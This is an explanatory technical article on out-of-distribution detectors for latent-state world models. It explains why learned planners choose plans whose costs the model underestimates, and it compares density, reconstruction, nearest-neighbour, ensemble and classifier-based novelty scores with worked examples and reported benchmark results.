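# Out-of-distribution classifiers over latent states: marking where a reinforcement-learning planner can be trusted

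## Why does a planner fail outside the data it learned from?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) classifier over latent states is a neural network that estimates whether a situation resembles the data another learned system was trained on. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting towards a goal, it can accompany a planner, which uses a learned model of the world to search for good actions. The model predicts well in situations like those in its training data but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Because the planner looks for the plan with the best predicted outcome, it tends to select plans whose outcomes the model overestimates. The classifier marks where the model's predictions can be trusted.

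### States, actions and world models

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position in a maze. The agent takes an action, such as a short move to the left, and the environment moves to the next state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. If users can set different goals, the policy also takes the goal as an input. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scoring rule for such tasks, which gives −1 for every step spent away from the goal and 0 at the goal, so the shortest route earns the highest total.

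Learning by trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (Kobanda, Radji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of video games, where live exploration is expensive but studios have large logs of human play.

The recordings often consist of camera images, which are too bulky to plan with directly. An encoder is a network that compresses each image into a short vector of numbers, the latent state. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder that summarises a frame of 224 by 224 pixels in 192 numbers. A world model then takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Training reduces the squared distance between each prediction and the latent state of the frame that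 actually followed. To look further ahead, the model takes each prediction as input along with the next action. The resulting sequence of states is called a rollout, a term also used for the real states that those actions produce in the environment.

The support of a dataset is the set of states, or state-action pairs, that the recordings cover. Inputs inside the support are in-distribution, and inputs outside it are out-of-distribution (OOD). If a robot only ever drove down the middle of the corridors, the recordings contain no collisions, so training didn't force the world model to learn what a wall does. Uncertainty caused by missing data is called epistemic, and here a few recorded collisions would reduce it by teaching the model about walls. More data doesn't remove randomness in the environment, such as the throw of a die, which stays unpredictable even after a million recorded throws.

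Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, measured how thin data coverage affects planning in PushT, a simulated task in which a small pusher must move a T-shaped block to a target position. They divided the workspace into an 8 by 8 grid and counted how often the block appeared in each cell. Before any further training, planning with LeWorldModel succeeded in 100% of trials that began in well-covered cells and 80% of those that began in sparse ones. One-step predictions were also less accurate in the sparse cells. These cells lie mostly near the edge of the workspace, where pushing may be harder anyway, so missing data may not explain the whole gap. Showing the model the rare positions more often during training did not detectably improve planning, but this only repeated existing recordings.

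### Two ways to search for a plan

A world model predicts the outcomes of actions, and the planner chooses which actions to take. In the simplest arrangement, the user supplies an image of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a latent state. The planner then looks for the action sequence that minimizes the squared distance between this goal state and the last state of the predicted rollout.

The most common search procedure for this is the cross-entropy method (CEM). With the settings that Maes and colleagues used on PushT, it runs as follows:

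1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
2. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites".
4. Replace the mean and spread of the distribution with those of the elites.
5. Repeat up to 30 times and return the final mean as the plan.

One plan can take 9,000 rollouts, each covering 25 steps of the environment, and CEM is still not guaranteed to find the best action sequence. Other methods don't sample sequences, but repeatedly adjust the actions along the slope of the predicted cost.

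Small prediction errors add up over a long rollout. Model predictive control (MPC) limits this by replanning. The agent executes only the first few actions of the plan, observes where it is, and searches again from there. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) plan five actions ahead and execute one before the next search. Replanning corrects the starting point of each search but not the prediction errors made during it.

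For distant goals, a planner can instead search over a graph of landmarks. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) uses previously visited states as the nodes. A learned distance function estimates how many steps the agent needs to get from one node to another, and the planner drops every link longer than a set limit. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm then finds a chain of waypoints from start to goal, and a policy that only has to manage short distances steers the agent from one waypoint to the next. ProQ, by Kobanda and colleagues, replaces the stored states with a small set of learned landmarks, or keypoints. At every step, the planner sends the agent towards the keypoint that gives the smallest total distance from the agent to the keypoint and then along the graph to the goal. The distances depend on direction, since dropping off a ledge is easier than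 climbing back.

### Why searching harder can make things worse

Suppose a planner compares three plans.

| Plan | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

The planner picks C because its predicted cost, 1, is the lowest, but C has the worst actual outcome of the three. The model's predictions are exact for A and nearly exact for B. If the search had not found C, the planner would have chosen B, which is the best plan.

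Some plans get a low predicted cost because they really are cheap, and others only because the model's estimate is too low. Ranking plans by predicted cost favors both kinds. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the predicted cost as the real cost plus a prediction error. An error shared by all candidates doesn't change which plan is chosen, so only the part that varies between plans matters. Suppose *N* plans have the same real cost, and their errors scatter around zero with standard deviation σ. The plan with the lowest predicted cost is then the one with the most negative error, and its predicted cost is below the real cost by about σ√(2 ln *N*), which is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. This effect, called the "optimizer's curse", grows as the planner searches more candidates, even though the model is no worse. The formula assumes independent errors and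 a fixed list of candidates, but the cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps drawing new candidates close to earlier winners, so the paper treats the formula as a prediction to test.

Jia and colleagues used the planner's own cost function to score a plan known to work. If that plan scored better than everything CEM tried, the search had missed it. Otherwise, the model had overrated a bad plan. On PushT, the search had missed the good plan in 17 of 20 failures. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the working plan never scored better than CEM's own candidates. The cost function itself worked there when computed from the real final image, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When it was computed from the predicted image, the AUROC was only 0.54. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference between the two benchmarks to the world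 model, which is accurate near its training data and inaccurate away from it. Extra search helps near the training data, but farther away it mostly just lowers the predicted cost.

Graph planners have the same weakness. If the learned distance function wrongly puts two remote states close together, the shortest path will run through the false link. One bad estimate among thousands of correct ones can be enough to cause this. Eysenbach and colleagues call such a link a "wormhole". They trained several distance networks and combined their estimates, which they found crucial when the observations were images.

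*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested how success changes as the planner keeps optimizing. It ran CEM on Wall, a task in which the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, and executed the current plan in the simulator after every iteration. The world model was DINO-WM, which uses a ready-made image encoder. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved, although its predicted end state almost always looked like ordinary data. Restricting each action to the range found in the training data lowered that failure rate only to 37%, so actions that are each within range can still mislead the model in combination. Faulty recordings, in which the position labels disagree with the images, are partly responsible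 for the failures on Wall.

How often this happens depends on the task and the search method. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, Tian and colleagues found shares of lost problems between 0% and 68%, with six of the 13 at 8% or less. CEM lost no problems on PointMaze, where a ball rolls through a maze. Agrawal and colleagues had already found that CEM's predicted and true costs stayed close on that task, while a planner that follows the slope of the cost produced a large gap between them. *CriticJEPA* (2026) also reports that, for a slope-following planner in a simulated maze, extra optimisation mainly improved the model's score and did little for the executed outcome. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), however, every planner tested predicted about 2 more in total reward than it received at the shortest planning horizon,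 whatever its search method. The paper attributes this overestimate to the training of the value function, the network that estimates reward beyond the end of the plan.

### How much the wrong choice can cost

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a limit on the damage. Write *P*(*u*) for the predicted cost of a plan *u* and *T*(*u*) for its true cost. Let *c* be the plan the planner chooses, the one with the lowest *P*, and let *b* be the plan with the lowest *T*. Let *g* be the largest gap between *P* and *T*, in either direction, among all the candidates. Then the excess cost of the chosen plan is at most twice the largest gap:

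*T*(*c*) − *T*(*b*) ≤ 2*g*

The proof is short. The true cost of *c* exceeds its predicted cost by at most *g*. The predicted cost of *c* is no higher than that of *b*, or the planner would have chosen *b*. And the predicted cost of *b* exceeds its true cost by at most *g*. In one line:

*T*(*c*) ≤ *P*(*c*) + *g* ≤ *P*(*b*) + *g* ≤ *T*(*b*) + 2*g*

The limit of 2*g* can't be lowered to a smaller multiple of *g*. Two plans with true costs 0 and 2*g* may both have predicted cost *g*, and a planner that breaks the tie the wrong way picks the plan that costs 2*g* more. In the example with three plans, the largest gap is 8, on plan C, so the limit is 16. The actual excess is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

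Instead of *g*, developers usually monitor the validation error, which is the average prediction error on recordings held back from training. You and colleagues show why it cannot stand in for *g*. As long as the planner's rollouts stay within the support, the two are still related. If the rollouts visit no state more than ten times as often as the data do, the mean squared error along them is at most ten times the mean squared error on the data. Outside the support, no such factor exists. A model can have zero error on every state in the data and any error elsewhere, because the average excludes those other states. In the example, the error averages 0.25 over A and B but is 8 on C.

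The paper then concludes that the correlation between validation error and success must tend to zero. The argument shows only that the two are not guaranteed to be correlated, and they may still be correlated in practice.

The direction of an error also matters. You et al. call a plan with a low predicted cost and a high true cost a "hole", and prove a tighter bound, in which the excess cost is at most *P*(*b*) − *T*(*b*) plus the depth of the deepest hole. For the three plans this gives −0.5 + 8 = 7.5, less than half the first limit. If the model had predicted a cost of 17 for C, an equal error in the other direction, the planner would have picked B and lost nothing. An overestimate does harm only when it makes the planner pass over a good plan. Squared error does not distinguish between overestimates and underestimates.

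In their last lemma, You et al. show that if the world model is linear throughout, the predicted cost is bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. They conclude that holes require a nonlinear model. The proof rules out extra minima, but the single minimum can still be in the wrong place. For example, a linear model that fits open floor perfectly would still predict a straight walk through a wall.

### Validation error and success in practice

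You et al. then trained world models on PushT and on TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms. They used two training objectives and three random seeds for each, and planned with every model using CEM. Across all runs, validation error had almost no rank correlation with success (0.024). Success had a rank correlation of 0.62 with a measure of how well predicted rollouts matched real ones on the states the planner reached. Three PushT models with validation errors between 0.0089 and 0.0103 had success rates from 78% to 92%. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation error succeeded 90% of the time, while the checkpoint saved one epoch (a full pass through the data) earlier succeeded 98% of the time.

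These samples are small, and the paper calls for a repetition with five seeds and attributes part of the PushT difference to one weak run. Choosing models by the better measure also brought no advantage over choosing them by success itself. Cheung and He warn that a test of 50 trials cannot resolve differences below roughly 4 to 7 percentage points. In their experiments, the success rate of unchanged models varied by up to 26 points between evaluation seeds, so a difference of 8 points between two checkpoints proves little.

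Other work also supports the general finding, however. Cheung and He saved 15 PushT checkpoints from three training runs and found a correlation of −0.010 between one-step error and planning success. The first epoch of their additional training cut the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points, but after that the error kept falling while success stayed flat. Validation error therefore seems useful for identifying a poor model but not for ranking good ones. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest one-step error would have selected the worst of three for distant goals.

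Prediction error and task success can diverge because the encoder has collapsed, as well as because the planner has left the training data. A collapsed encoder gives nearly all observations the same latent state, which is easy to predict. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a model with this problem whose prediction error fell by orders of magnitude while its success on one dataset dropped from 78.4% to 28.0%.

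To isolate the effect of missing data, You et al. built artificial systems with known behaviour. The planner had no excess cost when its actions kept the state within the region of the data, or when the system was linear. When neither condition held, the excess cost rose from 0.61 to 11.9 as the nonlinearity grew. The theoretical limit for the 11.9 case was 564, so the theory is much better for identifying the danger than for predicting its size.

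### A second model to mark the first one's limits

You et al. identify two direct ways to deal with holes: collect new data in the affected region, or add a penalty to the predicted cost of plans that leave the data. The penalty requires a way to tell where the data end, which an ordinary world model doesn't provide. It returns a next latent state in the same form for any input, whether the training data contained a thousand similar cases or none.

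A second model, trained on the same recordings, can fill this gap by scoring how closely a latent state resembles them. Kobanda and colleagues use such a classifier to keep their keypoints in reachable parts of the maze, and *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) adds a novelty penalty to the cost of every plan that CEM considers. The second model only has to flag plan C as OOD, not predict its true cost. Any penalty above 3 then raises C's predicted cost above B's 4, and the planner picks B.

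## How can a model learn where its training data end?

A detector gives each latent state *z* an OOD score, which should rise as *z* becomes less like the training data. Training the detector is harder than training an ordinary classifier, which has examples of every class, because the robot's recordings contain only familiar states. The recordings also have no labels to distinguish places the robot can't reach from those it just hasn't visited.

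Five kinds of score are common. Density models, autoencoders and nearest-neighbour distances need only the recorded states. Ensembles compare several world models trained on the same recordings. Classifiers learn to separate the recorded states from artificial ones, called negatives, which represent everything outside the data.

### Density models

A density model estimates *p*(*z*), a measure of how thickly the training data lie around *z*, and the OOD score is −log *p*(*z*). One popular design, the normalising flow, is an invertible network *f* that maps the data onto a bell-shaped distribution with a known density *g*. The density of the data then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

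log *p*(*z*) = log *g*(*f*(*z*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*z*|

The first term is high when *f*(*z*) lands near the centre of the bell. The second, the volume term, measures how strongly *f* stretches the space around *z*. Suppose *z* is a single number and the data follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. The right flow is *f*(*z*) = (*z* − 3)/0.5, which stretches distances by a factor of 2. The density is then 0.399 × 2 ≈ 0.8 at *z* = 3 and 0.0003 at *z* = 5.

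The flows studied in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) handle longer vectors by stacking many simple layers. Each layer leaves half of the vector unchanged and uses it to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. Such a layer is easy to invert, and its volume term is the sum of the log scales. Training maximises the average log *p* over the data, and scoring a new state takes one pass through the network.

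A normalizing flow can reshape a single bell-shaped distribution but cannot split it into separate pieces. If the data come from two closed rooms, the flow therefore places a thin strip of probability density across the wall between them. To avoid this, Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, start instead from a distribution whose topology matches that of the data.

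Flow matching, a newer design, learns a velocity field *v*(*z*, *t*) that gradually carries data states into random noise as *t* goes from 0 to 1. Each training step draws a data state *z*, a noise vector *w* and a time *t*. The network receives the intermediate point (1 − *t*)*z* + *tw* and learns to output the direction *w* − *z*. Computing an exact density from this field requires adding up how much the field spreads out along the whole path, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, avoid this by following the field from *z* to its end point and using the squared length of the end point as the score. Familiar states should end where noise usually lies, and unfamiliar ones farther out. Of the several kinds of score they trained on successful robot demonstrations only, this one detected failures best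 overall.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) shortens the path to a single step, with the score |*z* + *v*(*z*, 0)|². If training draws the noise independently of the data, the ideal velocity at time 0 is −*z*, because the noise averages to zero. The score is then zero wherever the network has learned its task perfectly. It therefore measures training error rather than density, which makes the method similar to the next family.

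### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder uses an encoder *E* to compress *z* through a narrow layer and a decoder *D* to reconstruct it. The score is the reconstruction error, |*z* − *D*(*E*(*z*))|². Training minimises this error on the recorded states, and the method relies on the error staying high elsewhere. It takes little compute, since it needs one small network and one pass per state. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work that detected anomalies in mobile robots using the error of a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise in the narrow layer.

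An autoencoder can fail to identify unfamiliar states, because it may learn a rule that restores them too. If the training data lie along a straight line and the network learns to project onto that line, it restores every point on the line perfectly, including points a hundred times farther out than any in the data.

Random network distillation removes this shortcut. It trains a network *P* on the recorded states to match the output of another network *T*, whose weights are random and fixed. The score is |*P*(*z*) − *T*(*z*)|². Copying the input doesn't help, because *P* has to match *T*'s arbitrary output. According to Xu and colleagues, detectors of this type have outperformed ensembles in practice but are sensitive to network design.

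### Distance to the nearest training points

The third family needs no training. The developer stores a bank of recorded latent states and scores a new state by its average distance to the *k* nearest ones:

*s*(*z*) = (1/*k*) Σ |*z* − *z*ⱼ|, summed over the *k* nearest states *z*ⱼ in the bank

Coordinates with large numerical ranges would dominate the distance, so researchers usually divide each one by its standard deviation first. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) uses *k* = 50 and a bank of 1,500 frames. The heavy computation comes at planning time. With a bank of that size, a CEM planner that tries 9,000 rollouts and scores only the last state of each has to compute 13.5 million distances for a single plan.

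A variant that needs less computation, the Mahalanobis distance, summarises the bank by its mean μ and covariance Σ, and the score is (*z* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − μ). Image classifiers can use a separate mean for each class, but a planner's recordings have no classes. With a single mean and two equally visited rooms, the lowest score would be in the middle of the wall between them.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

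An ensemble is a set of *M* world models with different random starting weights. Where the recordings are plentiful, all of them learn the same predictions. Elsewhere the data leave the predictions open, and the models tend to differ. If *F*ₘ(*z*, *a*) is the next latent state that model *m* predicts after action *a*, and *F̄* is the average prediction, the score is

*s*(*z*, *a*) = (1/*M*) Σ |*F*ₘ(*z*, *a*) − *F̄*(*z*, *a*)|²

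This score depends on the action, so it can flag an unfamiliar action in a familiar state. Training and prediction both take *M* times as much compute as for a single model. The models can also make the same wrong prediction, for instance because they share an architecture that extrapolates linearly.

When the models output probabilities, a formula from information theory separates uncertainty due to missing data, called epistemic uncertainty, from randomness. It measures the models' disagreement as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that a door will open and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. If both models give 50%, the average and the individual predictions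 all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero and all the uncertainty is put down to randomness.

### A classifier trained against negatives

The classifier ψ takes a latent state and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the state is in-distribution. To train it, the developer draws data states from the density *p* and negatives from another density *q*, and minimises the cross-entropy

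*L* = −λ E_p[log ψ(*z*)] − E_q[log(1 − ψ(*z*))]

Here E_p and E_q are averages over the data and the negatives. The first term penalizes low outputs on the data, and the second, high outputs on the negatives. The weight λ sets how much more a mistake on the data counts than one on the negatives.

What does the best possible classifier output? Written as an integral, the loss is

*L* = −∫ [λ*p*(*z*) log ψ(*z*) + *q*(*z*) log(1 − ψ(*z*))] d*z*

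A flexible enough network can choose ψ(*z*) separately at every point, so it minimises the loss by making the bracket as large as possible at each *z*. The bracket has a single peak, where its derivative with respect to ψ is zero:

λ*p*/ψ = *q*/(1 − ψ)

Solving for ψ gives

ψ(*z*) = λ*p*(*z*) / (λ*p*(*z*) + *q*(*z*))

The classifier therefore learns to compare two densities. Its output is 0.5 where *p* = *q*/λ, so this boundary moves whenever the developer changes the negatives or the weight λ. Since log(ψ/(1 − ψ)) = log λ + log(*p*/*q*), changing λ shifts the log-odds of every state by the same amount. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that changing λ therefore doesn't affect the ranking of states or the AUROC. For an ideal classifier, λ = 1000 with a threshold of 0.5 gives the same boundary as λ = 1 with a threshold of about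 0.001.

ProQ, the keypoint planner by Kobanda and colleagues, trains its classifier in this way. It blends recorded states to make two kinds of negatives, each with its own term in the loss, so *q* is the sum of their densities. Training raises the weight λ until the classifier's output on the data reaches a target just below 1, and λ quickly settled around 1,000. The classifier is small, with three hidden layers of 512 units, and takes 16 numbers as input. Training it together with the encoder, the distance function and the policy took six to eight hours on one GeForce GTX 1080, an old consumer graphics card.

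The same identity has uses beyond OOD detection. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a maze planner to classify whether two observations occurred a given number of steps apart or were matched at random. With *N* random pairs for every real one, λ is 1/*N*, and the log-odds equal log(*p*/*q*) − log *N*. Adding log *N* gives the log of the density ratio, which estimates how much more likely one place is to follow the other than by chance. The planner uses this ratio to judge which moves lead towards the goal.

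### A worked example on a line

For example, a robot that moves along a line might have recorded its position in two rooms, one from 0 to 4 and the other from 6 to 10. The data are uniform over these 8 units, so *p* = 1/8 = 0.125 in the rooms and 0 elsewhere. The negatives are uniform from −5 to 15, so *q* = 1/20 = 0.05 throughout that range.

With λ = 1, the ideal classifier outputs 0.125/(0.125 + 0.05) = 0.71 in the rooms. The output is this low even for perfectly familiar states because negatives also fall inside the rooms. With λ = 1000, it rises to 125/125.05 = 0.9996. Between the rooms, the output is 0 for both values of λ, because the training data have zero density there and multiplying zero by λ still gives zero.

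Now suppose a passage connects the rooms and one recorded state in 1,000 lies in it. The density there is 0.001/2 = 0.0005. The classifier outputs 0.01 with λ = 1, which prevents the planner from using the passage, and 0.91 with λ = 1000, which allows the planner to use it.

A high weight also amplifies the effect of measurement noise. Suppose the gap is a solid wall again, but the recorded positions contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a few of them fall inside the wall. At the wall's centre their density is about 0.0001, and with λ = 1000 the classifier outputs 0.68 there.

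| Place | λ = 1 | λ = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a room | 0.71 | 0.9996 |
| Gap with no recorded states | 0 | 0 |
| Passage with 1 state in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Centre of the wall, noisy positions | 0.002 | 0.68 |

At λ = 1,000, every point in the noisy wall scores at least 0.68, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the whole wall as in-distribution. The classifier has no information to distinguish a rare but real passage from an equally rare measurement error. An output of 0.95 requires λ = 7.6 in the rooms but λ = 1,900 in the passage, so choosing λ to meet a target output on average over the data can leave the passage classified as out-of-distribution.

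The choice of negatives matters at least as much. If they cover a range ten times as wide, *q* is ten times lower, which has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. If they lie only outside the rooms, below 0 and above 10, the gap contains neither data nor negatives, so both densities are zero there and the formula becomes 0/0. The loss then doesn't constrain the output in the gap, and a smooth network will probably keep its output high from one room to the other. The loss also doesn't constrain the output at a position such as 30, beyond all the negatives, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

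Covering the whole space with negative examples is feasible on a line but not in high dimensions. A grid with ten values per axis has 100 points in a two-dimensional maze and 10¹⁶ in a 16-dimensional space. Kobanda and colleagues acknowledge that their blended states miss parts of the space once states have more than two dimensions, and they suggest using known maps or pretrained world models to find better negatives.

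### Why a high density does not mean a familiar state

A 2018 study by Nalisnick and colleagues cast doubt on density models, which seem to avoid the choice of negatives and had for many years been the natural candidate for OOD detection. The researchers trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scored photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The flow assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers, which scored 2.39 bits per dimension (lower means more likely), than to unused CIFAR-10 photographs, which scored 3.46. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 against 2.96 for clothing.

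The result also held for two other kinds of generative model, and stopping the training early did not prevent it. Flows whose volume term is the same for all images had the same problem, so the volume term does not explain it on its own, even though it was clearly higher for the house numbers. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect is strongest when the foreign images are simpler than the training images.

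An input unlike the training data can still have a high density. In a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution over 192 numbers, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √192 ≈ 14 away from it. The centre is about *e*⁹⁶ times as dense as the region where the samples lie, yet the volume around it is so small that practically no sample falls there. LeWorldModel's training pushes its 192-number latent states towards this distribution, so a density score would rate the all-zero latent state as the most familiar.

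Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, responded with a test that flags inputs whose log density is unusually high or low compared with the values the model typically assigns to its training data. The test would flag the all-zero state because its density is too high. It detected the out-of-distribution images in several of the difficult cases from the year before.

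Another response starts from the classifier formula ψ = λ*p*/(λ*p* + *q*), in which ψ rises and falls with *p* alone if *q* is constant. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a density score ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier trained against uniform noise would. A density model therefore has uniform noise as its negatives, in effect, and these are poor negatives because telling photographs from random pixels teaches little about telling one sort of photograph from another. Zhang (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argues that the ratio *p*/*q* is the principled score, rather than a correction for a faulty density. One can estimate the ratio by fitting two generative models, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) uses a single binary classifier.

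### The choice of representation

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes another weakness, which even a perfect density model has. Density is the amount of data per unit of space, so it changes when the coordinates stretch or shrink. In the example on the line, the passage is 2 units long and has a density of 0.0005, far below the rooms' 0.125. Suppose an encoder compresses the passage to a length of 0.004 and leaves the rooms as they are. The passage's density rises to 0.001/0.004 = 0.25, twice that of the rooms. The place with the least data now looks the most familiar, although the robot and the recordings have not changed.

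Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can give each point any positive density. The typicality test fails in the same way. Forcing the latent states into a standard normal distribution does not help either, because in two or more dimensions a further change of coordinates can swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution.

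These proofs use representations designed to mislead a detector, and the paper acknowledges that people rarely design them this way. But an encoder trained to make prediction easy isn't specifically trained to preserve densities, so milder distortions are still likely.

The ratio *p*/*q* avoids this problem. Compressing the passage also packs its negatives more tightly, raising *q* from 0.05 to 25, so the ratio stays at 0.01. This holds only if the negatives pass through the same encoder as the data. Negatives drawn uniformly in the latent space would make the ratio depend on the coordinates again. The ratio also requires an explicit guess about what anomalies look like, as Le Lan and Dinh point out.

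### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that most OOD detectors for images reuse a network trained to assign labels. These detectors measure whether the network's internal features are unusual or its label is uncertain, but neither measurement establishes whether the image comes from a different distribution. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs can be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a cat even if its training data included similar photographs. The same network can also confidently label an aeroplane as a dog.

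Their criticism extends to the other families. For density models, they give a one-dimensional example in which the data are normally distributed around 0 and the foreign inputs around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The exact density model separates the two with an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the data infinitely far to the left reaches 0.92, because it ranks inputs by how far right they lie. A classifier trained against the correct negatives also reaches 0.92, but one trained against negatives around −2 learns the opposite ranking and scores 0.08.

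Li and colleagues confirmed this dependence on the negatives in an experiment with images. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but often missed hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports a related failure in detectors that combine several internal signals. Fitting these detectors on some foreign datasets helped them detect new images from those datasets, but not images from a foreign dataset left out of the fitting.

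The argument about ensembles is that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, and would vanish with unlimited data from familiar places even though unfamiliar places would still exist. Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a single linear layer on fixed features, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew. A linear layer has few parameters, so enough data determine its output everywhere. Large world models are more flexible, and an ensemble of them may still disagree in places without data, so the demonstration applies to them only in part.

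The objection applies less to a classifier over latent states, whose score does not come from a labelling task. It is trained to separate data from negatives, which addresses the right question. Li and colleagues accept this approach when the negatives represent what the system will encounter. They consider that unrealistic for self-driving cars, where each unexpected situation is different. A maze is a much easier case, because the states outside the data are walls and the space beyond them. Even a correct classification is only indirectly useful, however, because the planner needs to know whether the world model is accurate at *z*, and the model may predict accurately even when a wall has an unfamiliar colour.

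### States that the encoder merges

No score computed from the latent state *z* can distinguish two states that the encoder maps to the same *z*. Suppose a robot has recorded an open doorway thousands of times and never a closed glass door, and its encoder produces the same vector for both. The detector must then either wrongly accept the closed door or wrongly reject the open one. The world model also receives the same vector for both, so it will predict that the robot passes through either.

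Out-of-distribution detection can fail even when the features of familiar and foreign inputs only nearly merge. Li and colleagues trained an image network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. To estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. On a difficult test set, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with features from a very large network.

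Training an encoder to be better at its main task does not reliably make it better at separating familiar inputs from foreign ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared image classifiers trained with different recipes and found that OOD detection improved with accuracy at first, then declined as accuracy rose further. Some high-accuracy recipes compress the features, so familiar and foreign images overlap more. Kobanda and colleagues reduce this risk by also training the encoder on the OOD classifier's loss, which encourages the encoder to keep training data and negatives apart.

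### Making distance track novelty

Fang and colleagues found that LeWorldModel loses information about novelty between its inner layers and its output. The encoder divides an image into patches, computes a vector for each, and produces the latent state that the planner uses. They scored the average patch vector and the final latent state by their distance to the 50 nearest training frames. They measured how well each score, averaged over the last three steps of an episode, separated failed episodes from successful ones. On PushT, the AUROC was 0.76 for the patch vectors and 0.44 for the final latent state, which is slightly worse than guessing.

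Their method, ATLAS, adds a term to the training loss that carries the distances between states over to the final latent space. For each batch of *N* images, it computes the distance between every pair of latent states, *d*_Z(*i*, *j*), and between the corresponding patch vectors, *d*_P(*i*, *j*). Dividing each set by its mean removes differences in scale. The added loss is the average squared mismatch:

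*L* = (1/*N*²) Σ (*d*_Z(*i*, *j*) − *d*_P(*i*, *j*))²

The patch distances are fixed at each step, so this term adjusts the final latent states to match them. If corresponding distances in the two spaces differ by at most ε, so do the nearest-neighbour scores, because each score is an average of such distances. This guarantee covers only the states compared. ATLAS also replaces the term in LeWorldModel's loss that prevents the encoder from collapsing.

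The table shows how well novelty predicted failure for each model. The true-state scores use the simulator's own coordinates and indicate how closely failures were linked to novelty in the first place.

| Score computed from | PushT | TwoRoom | Cube (robot arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, true state | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, patch vectors | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| LeWorldModel, final latent state | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
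| ATLAS, true state | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, patch vectors | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| ATLAS, final latent state | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

On PushT and Cube, ATLAS restored almost all of the lost signal. On TwoRoom, the final latent state improved less, from 0.55 to 0.64, and the gap between it and the patch vectors closed partly because the patch vectors became less informative. A score from the last three steps also comes late in the episode, when a failed episode may be in an unfamiliar state because it has already gone wrong.

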